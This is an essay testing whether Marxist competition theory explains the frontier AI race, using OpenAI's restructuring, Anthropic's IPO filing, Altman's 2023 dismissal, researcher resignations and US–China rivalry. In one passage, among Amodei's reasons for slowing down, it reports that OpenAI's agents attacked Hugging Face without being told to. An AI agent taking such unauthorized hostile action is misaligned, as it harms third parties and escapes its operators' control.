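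Under market pressure, OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. It had also planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped this part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, according to *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025).

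OpenAI gave these reasons publicly for changes that its investors and staff stood to gain from, so they deserve some suspicion. SoftBank's condition is better evidence, because funding depended on it. Even so, nothing forced OpenAI to stay at the frontier. Musk's email was about relevance, and a nonprofit can survive for decades without it. OpenAI could have remained a small research group that lived on donations and published safety papers, as several organisations do.

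Competition may therefore affect labs mainly by selection. People who want to build the most capable models have to accept investors' terms, and those who refuse end up doing something else. On this reading, the argument's first premise, that frontier labs operate as capitals, is true almost by definition, because an organisation that doesn't operate as one won't stay at the frontier for long. This is a weaker claim than saying that competition leaves founders no choice, but it is enough to explain why all the frontier companies behave in much the same way, including one whose founders set out to be different.

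### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had a public-benefit purpose from the start, and its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders can therefore object or sell their shares, but they cannot vote the leadership out.

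According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down further unless the rest of the industry does too. If this reading is right, Anthropic has stated the second and third premises of the Marxist argument in a legal document.

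Warnings about competition in a prospectus call for some caution. American companies list every threat they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out, and almost all of them list competition. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic goes further than most, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that wants money for an ambitious research programme also has an interest in describing it as unavoidable.

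The filing also describes a case where Anthropic did slow down. It delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and so affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they opened 34% higher on November 19. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors punish any delay, because protection against theft also protects a company's lead, which gave shareholders a selfish reason to approve of this one.

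Delaying a launch for the public's sake would be a harder test. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma, an expert on AI standards, imagines a launch for which a company has already reserved computing power and promised delivery. The safety team asks for more testing, the sales team wants to go ahead, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma proposes that boards work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost.

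Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of a delay's financial effect. Its revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. If a delay had wiped out all of that growth and saved nothing on computing, the lost revenue would have equaled about 4% of the company's cash. A single delay of this length would not have threatened Anthropic's existence. The longer-term damage is harder to estimate, because customers who leave during a bad quarter may not come back, and the next valuation depends on whether investors think they will.

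### Pressure from profits that do not exist yet

In Marx's example, rivals adopt the new method because they are losing a shilling a day. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money for years, and investors kept giving them more, so a critic can fairly ask why a firm without profits would face the same pressure.

In *The anarchic AI race* (2025), Adam Booth, a British Marxist who writes for the Revolutionary Communist International, distinguishes pure speculation, such as the Dutch trade in tulip bulbs in the 1630s, from the manias that have accompanied real inventions such as railways and the internet. In the second kind, the hope of super-profits and "FOMO", the fear of missing out, drive investors. The hope corresponds to extra surplus value, the temporary gain of Marx's innovator, and the fear corresponds to the loss of those who keep the old method, although investors are now anticipating both the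 gain and the loss. Booth also believes that the boom is a bubble, but until it bursts it puts much the same pressure on a lab as a sound boom would.

Expectations about profit can discipline a firm as long as it depends on people who act on them. When a rival releases a better model, a lab that falls behind loses no revenue that day, but its valuation falls, its owners give up a larger share of the company in the next funding round, and suppliers may begin to ask for more money in advance. Competition therefore disciplines a frontier lab through the company's valuation rather than through the price of its product, as in Marx's workshop.

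This answer weakens the theory, however. Unlike the loss of a shilling a day, which is a fact, a valuation is an opinion about the distant future, and investors could hold a different one. If they decided that the most careful lab would win, because banks and hospitals will not buy from a company that has had a serious accident, the same mechanism would reward caution. Amodei's hope for a "Race to the Top" depends on something like this. The coercion is real as long as investors expect the most capable model to win, but the explanation then depends on a belief that Marx's account of competition does not supply.

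The mechanism also works differently at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies make very large profits from other businesses and could spend less on AI for years without running short of money. They are closer to Marx's rich Manchester manufacturers, who could choose how much to reinvest. In *Platform Capitalism* (2017), Nick Srnicek, a theorist of digital capitalism, argued that the big platforms started out in different businesses but keep entering each other's markets, because each looks for new data and profits in areas close to its own. His recent book *Silicon Empires* extends the argument to AI, which he treats as a struggle among companies with different plans for capturing the profits. Nobody knows yet whether most of those profits will go to chip makers, cloud companies, labs or the firms that build products on top, so a company that dominates one of these businesses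 has to worry that the money will end up in another.

The objection that AI labs have no income to lose was a good one in 2023, but it is weaker now. Anthropic has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, so it has something to lose in the present as well as the future.

### Few firms, hard competition

Only a handful of companies can afford to develop frontier models, and a few of them own the data centres that the others rent. This concentration is a problem for a theory that explains the race by competition, and several Marxists doubt that such industries are still competitive. Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy founded the monopoly-capital school, to which Foster belongs, with *Monopoly Capital* (1966). They argued that giant corporations are slow to replace old plant, and that they avoid price wars because each knows the others would match any cut.

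Google's history with chatbots supports both this view and its opposite. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation, but did not release it to the public. A good chatbot threatened the search engine that earned most of Google's money, and the company also worried about accuracy and its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot within about ten weeks. While Google felt safe, it held its chatbot back, much as Baran and Sweezy would expect, but it changed course when a small company began to compete with it.

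Baran and Sweezy's theory could account for the amount spent on AI. It makes an exception for what they called epoch-making innovations (the steam engine, the railway and the car), which created so many uses for investment that they transformed the whole economy. AI might be another. That would explain why the giant companies are investing so much, but not why they are in such a hurry.

The technofeudalism thesis goes further than the monopoly-capital school. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that the big platforms have replaced markets with private estates. Sellers on Amazon, for example, pay the company for access to customers much as peasants paid a lord for access to land. In his account, profit gives way to rent, which is income from owning something that others need. The French economist Cédric Durand made a related argument in *Technoféodalisme*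 (2020), that the digital giants grow rich more by capturing value than by producing it. If they are right, the AI race is strange, because a company that can live on rents has little reason to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to chips that will be obsolete in a few years.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, had raised this objection before the AI boom. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), he argued that companies such as Google and Amazon were behaving like capitalists rather than lazy landlords, because they were already spending enormous sums on research and equipment. In his view, Google uses workers and machines to produce a commodity, its search results, much as other capitalist firms do. He also criticised Brenner's school for defining capitalism so strictly, as exploitation by purely economic means, that any use of political power looks like a return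 to feudalism.

The economist Anwar Shaikh supplies the theory of competition that Morozov's argument needs. In *Capitalism* (2016), Shaikh writes that "real competition" is as different from the perfect competition of textbooks "as war is from ballet". In the textbooks, a market is competitive if it has many small firms, none of which can affect the price. In Shaikh's theory, a few large firms can compete as fiercely as many small ones if each has to cut costs and take customers from the others. He expects firms in the same industry to have different rates of profit at any one time, since some own newer equipment. Large profits at the leading firm therefore don't prove that it has a monopoly. Shaikh's test for competition is whether new capital can enter the industry and earn a similar return with the best methods available.

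By that test, the market for frontier models has been competitive so far. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by mid-2026 investors valued it above OpenAI. Musk founded xAI only in 2023. Within weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had taken back much of what it had lost on OpenRouter. The leader changes within a few months, and a firm pays extra for computing power to avoid turning customers away, so the industry looks much more like the war Shaikh describes than like a cartel or a feudal estate.

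Competition seems weaker among the companies that supply the labs. Newcomers have entered the market for models only with money and computing power from much larger companies, above all Microsoft, Amazon and Google, or from a few very rich people. Nvidia sells most of the chips. These suppliers earn money from whichever lab is ahead, which lets them charge something that looks a lot like rent. The monopoly-capital school and the technofeudalists may be right about this part of the industry. But the suppliers also compete with one another to design chips and build data centres, so even here the evidence for a settled monopoly is thin.

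Varoufakis or Durand could answer that the companies are spending so much because they hope to become landlords. A lab that owned the one model everybody needed could charge whatever it liked. This is plausible, and it is compatible with Shaikh's theory, because companies fighting over a future monopoly are still competing. The spending race fits real competition better than either rival view, but it may not always. If one company pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch it, the pressure from rivals would fade. Google's unreleased chatbot suggests that such a company might then take its time.

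## How much individual choice remains

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx says he has no wish to flatter capitalists or landlords, but he deals with them only as "personifications of economic categories", the human carriers of class relations and interests. In his theory, a mill owner is someone who does what capital requires. Marx adds that his standpoint "can less than any other make the individual responsible" for the relations that formed him, however far he may rise above them in his own mind.

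This rule of method does not show that character has no effect. Earlier in the preface, Marx compares his work to a physicist's, who observes a process where disturbances are fewest. An unusually kind or reckless owner would be such a disturbance. Marx also praises the English factory inspectors for their competence and freedom from partisanship, so he evidently thought it mattered who held some posts.

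To explain the AI race, Marxists need both their method and the last of the four premises, which is that leaders who decline to build more capable systems lose their funding or their position.

### Three meanings of "no choice"

People who say that lab leaders have no choice may mean any of three things:

1. *Compulsion*: leaders cannot act otherwise.
2. *Futility*: leaders can act otherwise, but the race goes on much as before.
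3. *Replacement*: leaders who act otherwise lose their position to someone who will race.

The heads of AI labs are not literally compelled to race. A mill hand who refused every employer went hungry, but Altman or Amodei could resign tomorrow and live comfortably. The competitive pressure applies only to someone who wants to keep a lab at the frontier. The Marxist argument doesn't need compulsion, because it would be enough either that rivals kept racing when one lab stopped or that labs replaced leaders who refused to race.

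Futility and replacement have different consequences. Suppose a lab gives its cautious chief executive a job for life. The lab will slow down in either case. The race will slow with it if replacement is all that keeps labs racing, but if futility is true, its rivals will carry on.

Selection can replace whole firms, leaving only labs willing to accept investors' terms. If two of ten groups of founders accept those terms, an observer five years later would find every frontier lab racing and might conclude that the founders had no choice, although eight groups refused.

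Investors can also replace a firm's leaders by voting them out or by withholding money until they leave. Voting gives investors little power in this industry. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, as do Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Google's parent. None of them needs to fear being voted out by ordinary shareholders, yet all three companies race. Either investors discipline these leaders through the cost of capital, or the leaders race for reasons of their own.

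One lab's restraint is futile to the extent that rivals do the work it declines to do, and they may do it later or more slowly. Suppose the leading lab is two months ahead and stops altogether. The frontier does not advance for two months, until the runner-up catches up. If the runner-up then works at 90% of the leader's speed, it needs 20 months to make the progress the leader would have made in 18. Stopping has therefore delayed that level of capability by four months. The delay would be longer if the remaining labs felt less hurried, and shorter if they hired the leader's researchers and rented its chips.

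A four-month lead gives a lab some time, so slowing down alone is only partly futile. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. By that standard, a lab with a short lead cannot gain enough time by itself.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board relied partly on this report when it voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site that covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

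The board was meant to win such a conflict. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Natasha McCauley, one of the four, testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat on the board. But it offered a job to every OpenAI employee, and hundreds said they would leave. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, who had reversed his position, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy the company.

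The theory predicts that formal control will give way to whoever controls the money and the skilled labour, as happened in this crisis. But the crisis is a poor test of whether a leader who slows down loses his place. Helen Toner, another of the four, wrote afterwards that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", Fortune (2023) reported. The directors' complaints were about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

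The crisis does offer some evidence that individual choices were futile, since each of three possible outcomes would have left a rich lab at the frontier. Altman could return, the staff could move to Microsoft and keep building there, or OpenAI could merge with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that, according to Sutskever's deposition, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about merging. The Marketing AI Institute notes that a merger would probably have put Amodei in charge, and that Toner disputes Sutskever's account of her part in the talks. But a merger would also have removed a competitor, which on the Marxists' own theory should have eased the competitive pressure.

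This episode is awkward for the idea that chief executives are personifications of capital. If one would do as well as another, Microsoft and the staff should have cared little who replaced Altman. They had financial reasons to want him back, or at least to want the turmoil to end. A planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to protect his company's investment. Those motives are compatible with the theory, but they also suggest that the people with the most money at stake did not consider the leader interchangeable.

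Afterwards, the overseers appear to have been replaced, though nobody has shown that investors asked for this. Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that was researching how to control very powerful AI. By the end of that year, it was also dissolving Campbell's team.

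### The release of ChatGPT

Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to testimony reported by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). The directors who had the legal power to restrain the company therefore took no part in a decision that sped up the race considerably.

Google and Anthropic also had chatbots but had not released them. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's managers hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, and a rumour about its work helped to start it.

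The theory predicts that once one firm releases such a product, the others must follow. Google followed within weeks, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot before long even if OpenAI had not. But Google had waited more than a year without suffering for it, so a few managers at OpenAI may have brought the commercial race forward by many months.

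Some leaders also enjoyed applying the pressure. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. The outside pressure on Google came from a strategy that someone at Microsoft had chosen.

### People who left to do it better

The theory predicts that a lab founded by people worried about the race will either stay small or join it. Anthropic's founders, who had quit OpenAI, joined the race, and by the summer of 2026 their company was leading it.

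Amodei writes that he had to decide whether to work in AI at all, and concluded that a careful company could lower the risk for the whole industry. One way he tries to do this is by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

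Anthropic's case for existing depends on the argument that if less responsible people will build the technology anyway, careful people lose nothing by building it first. Each lab that acts on this argument strengthens it for the others by giving them one more rival to worry about. Anthropic's founders made a real choice, and it probably intensified the competition they cited as their reason for making it.

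Disagreement inside OpenAI has repeatedly produced or strengthened a competitor. After leaving, Musk founded xAI, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, as The Verge (2026) notes. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that management would not give his team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic within weeks, according to Fortune (2024).

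Sutskever's next company is harder for the theory to explain. Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024, promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, so they were evidently willing to fund a lab that did not compete for customers. They might not fund one that stopped pursuing more capable AI, since that was what they were paying for.

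### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Leike, he left the industry.

Coxon's account of Anthropic is close to the Marxist one. He said that staff there understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they trust no rival to act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI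 and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on. This complicates the Marxist explanation, because leaders could correct an exaggerated fear of rivals without any change in the market.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If labs promoted only people who did not worry, the opposite would be likely. If Marks is right, any selection must be based on how people act, so someone can rise to the top of a lab while privately fearing its product, as long as the work gets done.

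The theory predicts that work will continue when one researcher leaves, and it did after Coxon resigned. That day, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and Anthropic was soon considering a new release.

Coxon nevertheless had an unusually large audience. By September 13 his first post had 169 million views, against about 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Amodei had called for slower development the day before, and now told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". It is hard to know how much Coxon contributed to Amodei's position. Amodei's essay gives two other reasons for it, that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. CTech's *Gambling with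 our lives* reports that Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might eventually be needed to prevent a global race. Amodei did not adopt this remedy, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is nearly always true for one researcher, whom a lab can replace in a few weeks. It may be false for several hundred who act together, because a lab that lost most of its staff would lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI staff demonstrated this power in 2023, when they used the threat of leaving to bring back a chief executive. They could use the same threat to demand a slower pace.

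### A company that stayed out

Apple is one of the world's richest companies, but it has not tried to build the most capable general-purpose models. It makes smaller ones for its own devices. Since 2024 it has offered its customers ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. In its 2025 financial year Apple spent about $13 billion on capital investment, roughly an eighth of what Amazon had planned for that year.

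A simple version of the theory predicts that Apple should suffer for holding back from the AI race, but its market value had passed $4 trillion by October 2025. A Marxist can fairly answer that Apple competes in phones, where it invests as much as it needs to. But Google, Meta and Microsoft also had profitable businesses of their own and chose to join the race. Apple's record refutes the claim that competition forces companies of this kind to join.

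Apple's example does not refute the claim that staying out is futile. Nobody slowed down because Apple stayed out, and the money it pays for Gemini helps Google to race. Apple may also be penalized later for its choice. OpenAI has bought a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, and if AI assistants replace the phone, Apple will depend on its rivals for the most valuable part of its product.

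### The people who started the race

Critics of the theory can argue that a few people with unusual beliefs started the race and that capital followed. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general intelligence, long before anyone could sell it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI. In 2017, after OpenAI's software beat an elite player of a video game, its founders concluded that they would "need a big computer", according to Sutskever's testimony. They started discussing for-profit ways to pay for one only after that.

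The beliefs were very unusual. Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, writes that Page, Google's co-founder, has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction by AI as "speciesist". Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Lovely adds that many of the first people to take the risk of extinction seriously went on either to do highly theoretical research or to start AI companies. An ordinary investor looking for profit in 2015 would have had little reason to start an AI company.

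The founders' motives may have been less lofty than they recall. At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from the company and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it never decided between these accounts. But the objection does not depend on the founders having been selfless, because vanity and a wish for control are also personal motives that competition between firms did not create.

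Marxists can concede that personal conviction started the AI race and still explain what came after. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar argument about capitalism in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). He thought Puritans had worked and saved out of religious conviction, and that the economy they helped to build then forced everyone else to work that way, whether or not they believed. Likewise, Altman's generation may have wanted to build general intelligence, while the companies that joined later had to respond to ChatGPT. Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai are career managers, and one can explain why they spent so much on AI after 2022 without attributing unusual beliefs to them.

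Competition also helps to explain which believers had influence. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the idea had followers for decades without setting off a commercial race. The believers who had influence were those who got money from Google or Microsoft. Timing alone cannot prove that competition made the difference, because neural networks also began to work much better around 2012, which would have attracted both believers and investors.

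The reply is good but gives up more than it first appears to. Marx's theory predicts that firms will look for cheaper methods and new products, but it does not predict that they will all try to build a general replacement for human thought. The founders brought that goal with them, and investors learned from them to value it. If they had believed in specialised tools for medicine and engineering, competition might have driven a race just as fast toward something less dangerous. On present evidence, ideas explain much of the direction of the race and competition explains much of its persistence. (How far social outcomes can be explained through individuals at all is a wider dispute among Marxists.)

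### What would tell the two explanations apart

If a lab's founders handed over to managers with no particular beliefs about superintelligence and the lab continued at the same speed, that would suggest competition sets its pace. If it slowed markedly under the same financial conditions, that would suggest the founders' beliefs had mattered more.

A long lead would also help show whether competition drives a lab's pace, because it removes the pressure from rivals. If a lab that was two years ahead kept going as fast anyway, its leaders' beliefs or plain desire for profit would be the more likely cause. So far no lab has held such a lead long enough to test this.

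The next evidence may come if investors start to prefer early profits to stronger models. A lab governed by competition should then shift its spending toward cheaper products, while one governed by belief should keep as much money as it can in frontier research and accept a lower valuation. Safe Superintelligence would be an especially useful case because it has no product to sell.

### Whether the account excuses executives

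Marx does not blame individuals for the relations in which they find themselves, but he does not claim that they have no responsibility for how they act within them. AI executives did not create the stock market, but they do decide when to release a model, whom to warn about it and which laws to oppose.

The excuse that competition leaves a lab no choice is weakest when the lab lobbies against regulation. Competition can explain why a lab will not accept a costly audit alone, but it does much less to explain why a lab would fight an audit that also binds its rivals. Axios reported in September that New York legislator Alex Bores had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A Marxist would reply, correctly, that firms commonly resist limits on their profits. But an executive who resists such limits cannot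 also claim that only the lack of common rules prevents the company from slowing down.

Karpf accepts that money steers the development of technology, but he argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not think the head of the leading company should set the pace. His argument does not depend on Amodei's character, and in that respect it is closer to Marx than the usual complaint about greedy executives is.

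The claim that someone worse would do the job is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed it in 1973 through the example of George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that George could reasonably refuse even if the research then went faster, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Anthropic's founders chose to do the work. They may have been right to if they have made the industry more careful, but they have to defend that as a claim about results. George also needed a job to support his family, while the founders of a frontier lab have far less need of theirs.

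## Rivalry between states

People in Washington who argue that "someone worse" would build advanced AI if American companies held back usually mean China. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. By September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent was ruling out a pause on the same grounds.

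Rivalry between states fits awkwardly into a theory about firms. A lab that falls behind pays more for capital and loses customers, but a government has no shareholders and raises its money through taxes. If the United States took over every American lab, it would end the competition among them but would probably still want them to beat China.

Barker (2019) notes that *Capital* contains very little explicit discussion of competition. He asks what follows from capitalism having many states rather than one, and how much weight a theory of capital should give to war. Since the First World War, some Marxists have answered that states compete in much the same way as firms.

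### Bukharin's national trusts

Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik who later helped to lead Soviet Russia, extended Marx's idea of centralisation to whole countries. His *Imperialism and World Economy* (1917) describes large firms absorbing small ones until a few trusts control each industry. Banks then tie the industries together, and the national economy comes to resemble "one gigantic combined trust" with the state as a partner, which he called a state capitalist trust. In his account, competition declines within each country as it intensifies between countries. In these terms, Germany's seizure of Belgium in 1914 was like a firm taking over a similar one, and Britain's seizure of Egypt was like a manufacturer buying a supplier.

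The methods of competition also change. Small firms cut their prices. Trusts can sell at a loss for years, or deny a rival credit and raw materials. States add tariffs, subsidies and finally armed force. Bukharin observes that each expansion of one state's military power "stimulates all the others". US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022, would fit his list as a case of a government denying a rival its raw materials.

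Bukharin writes that armaments were taking an ever larger share of state budgets, but his evidence is weaker than he suggests. In his own table, German military spending per head almost doubled between 1881–82 and 1908, but its share of the budget stayed at about 28%. In Austria-Hungary, the share fell from 27% to 23%. He admits that these figures leave out some extraordinary spending. Even so, part of the increase that alarmed him reflected growth in state spending overall.

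He also expected competition within each country to almost disappear. The opposite has happened in American AI, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another at least as hard as with anyone in China.

### The Soviet Union as one large firm

Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist born in Palestine, founded the group that became Britain's Socialist Workers Party. He used Bukharin's idea to explain the Soviet Union, which had abolished private capital. Trotsky had called it a "degenerated workers' state" that he believed still preserved something of the 1917 revolution. According to *The monetary and the military*, Cliff thought that a new ruling class had taken over by the end of the 1920s and that the system had become "bureaucratic state capitalism".

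Cliff therefore had to find competition in an economy with only one owner. He conceded in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia* (1948) that there was none inside the country. Taken by itself, the Soviet economy worked like a single enterprise. In a market economy, a shortage of shoes raises their price, and the higher profits attract capital into making more. In Russia the price might rise, but nothing obliged the planners to produce more. No factory bought machinery to compete with another, because the state owned both.

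Stalin could decide how much steel and cloth the Soviet Union made, but Cliff argued that competition from other powers determined his decision. This competition was mainly military, because Soviet industry was too backward to sell much on the world market and a state monopoly of foreign trade kept other countries' goods out. Cliff insisted that military rivalry had the same effect as competition for markets. Even if countries did not trade at all, it would force Russia's rulers to hold down wages relative to output, give each worker more machinery and put heavy industry before consumer goods.

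An arms race might require growth as well as weapons, as an invented example shows. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of goods a year and spend 10 of them on arms. One grows by 7% a year and the other doesn't grow. After ten years the first produces about 197 units and can spend nearly 20 on arms, which is still a tenth of its output. To match it, the second must spend nearly a fifth of its output, and ten years later almost two fifths. Its rulers have to invest in industry long before that, whether or not they care about profit.

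Cliff's followers did much to popularise the phrase "competitive accumulation", and they used it for both the pressure on firms and the pressure on states. Barker argues that competition governs the behaviour of Russia's rulers only when one looks at Russia as part of the world economy rather than in isolation.

Many Marxists rejected this. According to *Misunderstanding Capitalism*, a critic named Moody accepted that competition compels capitals to accumulate but denied that the military rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West was competition of that kind. Fifth International's *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism* objects that Cliff found accumulation in Russia but admitted that the law of value, Marx's name for the way markets regulate production, had no source there. According to Harman (1969), in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandell*, the Belgian economist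 Ernest Mandel argued that a drive to grow is not unique to capitalism. In *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts*, Mandel (1990) complained that Cliff had assumed what he needed to prove, that Soviet and Western societies were both capitalist.

Cliff himself pointed out that a capitalist with a million pounds to invest does not mind whether the profit comes from shoes or cannon, while a state preparing for war wants the cannon. He thought this difference changed little, because the cannon were still only a means of winning. But it is important, because a government might well decide that it has enough cannon, whereas the accumulation of money, as Marx described it, has no limit.

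### Two kinds of competition

Chris Harman, a British follower of Cliff, tried to explain why states and firms stay together, while still treating them as different things. Harman (1991) argues in *The state and capitalism today* that a firm develops alongside a particular country's laws, banks, skilled workers and political contacts, and would find it expensive to leave them. The state needs taxes, which depend on successful businesses. It can still turn on individual capitalists. The Nazis confiscated the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen's fortune, but they had to keep accumulation going. Harman compares officials to a company's managers, who must pursue growth but can choose how.

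Harman then claims that military and economic competition differ only in the form that accumulation takes. Economic competitors accumulate the means to produce more goods, and military competitors accumulate the means to fight wars. The claim fits most weapons poorly, because a missile in its silo, unlike a machine tool, adds nothing to next year's output. An arms race therefore requires economic growth but also slows it. The claim fits AI better, since the same chips and often the same models can serve a bank or an army. A country that builds data centres for commercial reasons gains military capacity almost as a by-product, and its rivals have reason to fear that capacity.

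Harman thought that states and firms were closest in the middle decades of the twentieth century. On an index he cites, trade in manufactures relative to world output fell from 1.2 in 1914 to 0.6 in 1950, when governments were trying to build every major industry at home, then rose to 1.4 by the mid-1980s. In his account, states and firms merged completely in some countries and only partly in others, but rival interests survived in both. Some businesses depend on military orders and others on exports, and each group tries to win officials over.

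The geographer David Harvey describes modern imperialism as a "contradictory fusion" of a capitalist and a territorial logic of power. *Imperialism and global political economy* (Callinicos, 2005) takes a similar view, arguing that economic competition between capitals and geopolitical competition between states were once separate but later merged. Feudal rulers expanded their territory and built up their armies without capitalism, which Brenner calls "political accumulation". The two kinds of competition merged in the late nineteenth century, when rulers needed an industrial economy to fight wars and firms needed tariffs, subsidies and sometimes naval force from the state.

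Harvey and Callinicos treat economic and geopolitical competition as distinct, so they can explain cases where one appears without the other. After 1945 the United States, Japan and West Germany competed fiercely in trade, but they belonged to one military bloc and did not arm against each other. Likewise, the US government worries far more about DeepSeek than about the French lab Mistral, although both compete with American companies.

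Callinicos was also right about China earlier than some of his opponents. In 2004 the Canadian Marxists Leo Panitch and Sam Gindin wrote that China would remain far from being a rival imperial power "for a good many decades". Callinicos answered a year later that American officials were already preparing for such a rival. He had earlier expected the great powers of the West to turn on each other after the Cold War, and admitted that he had been wrong.

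Competition between states is less clearly part of capitalism. In a reply to critics published by Progress in Political Economy, Callinicos writes that the state system is a dimension of the capitalist mode of production, and that Harvey's wording is vulnerable because it implies that the territorial logic comes from outside it. Callinicos accepts that states existed before capitalism but maintains that capitalism transformed them. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that states would stop competing without capitalism.

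### Chips, DeepSeek and drones

Anne Alexander's "The AI arms race", published in the journal International Socialism, applies this tradition to AI. Competition between states and competition between firms have fused most visibly in chips, where a few companies control the essential steps. Alexander reports that Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures them, has a near monopoly on the most advanced kinds. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and reportedly cost $370 million each. A government that wants to hold back a rival therefore needs influence over only a handful of firms. The United States has restricted sales to China and promised TSMC $6.6 billion towards a factory in Arizona.

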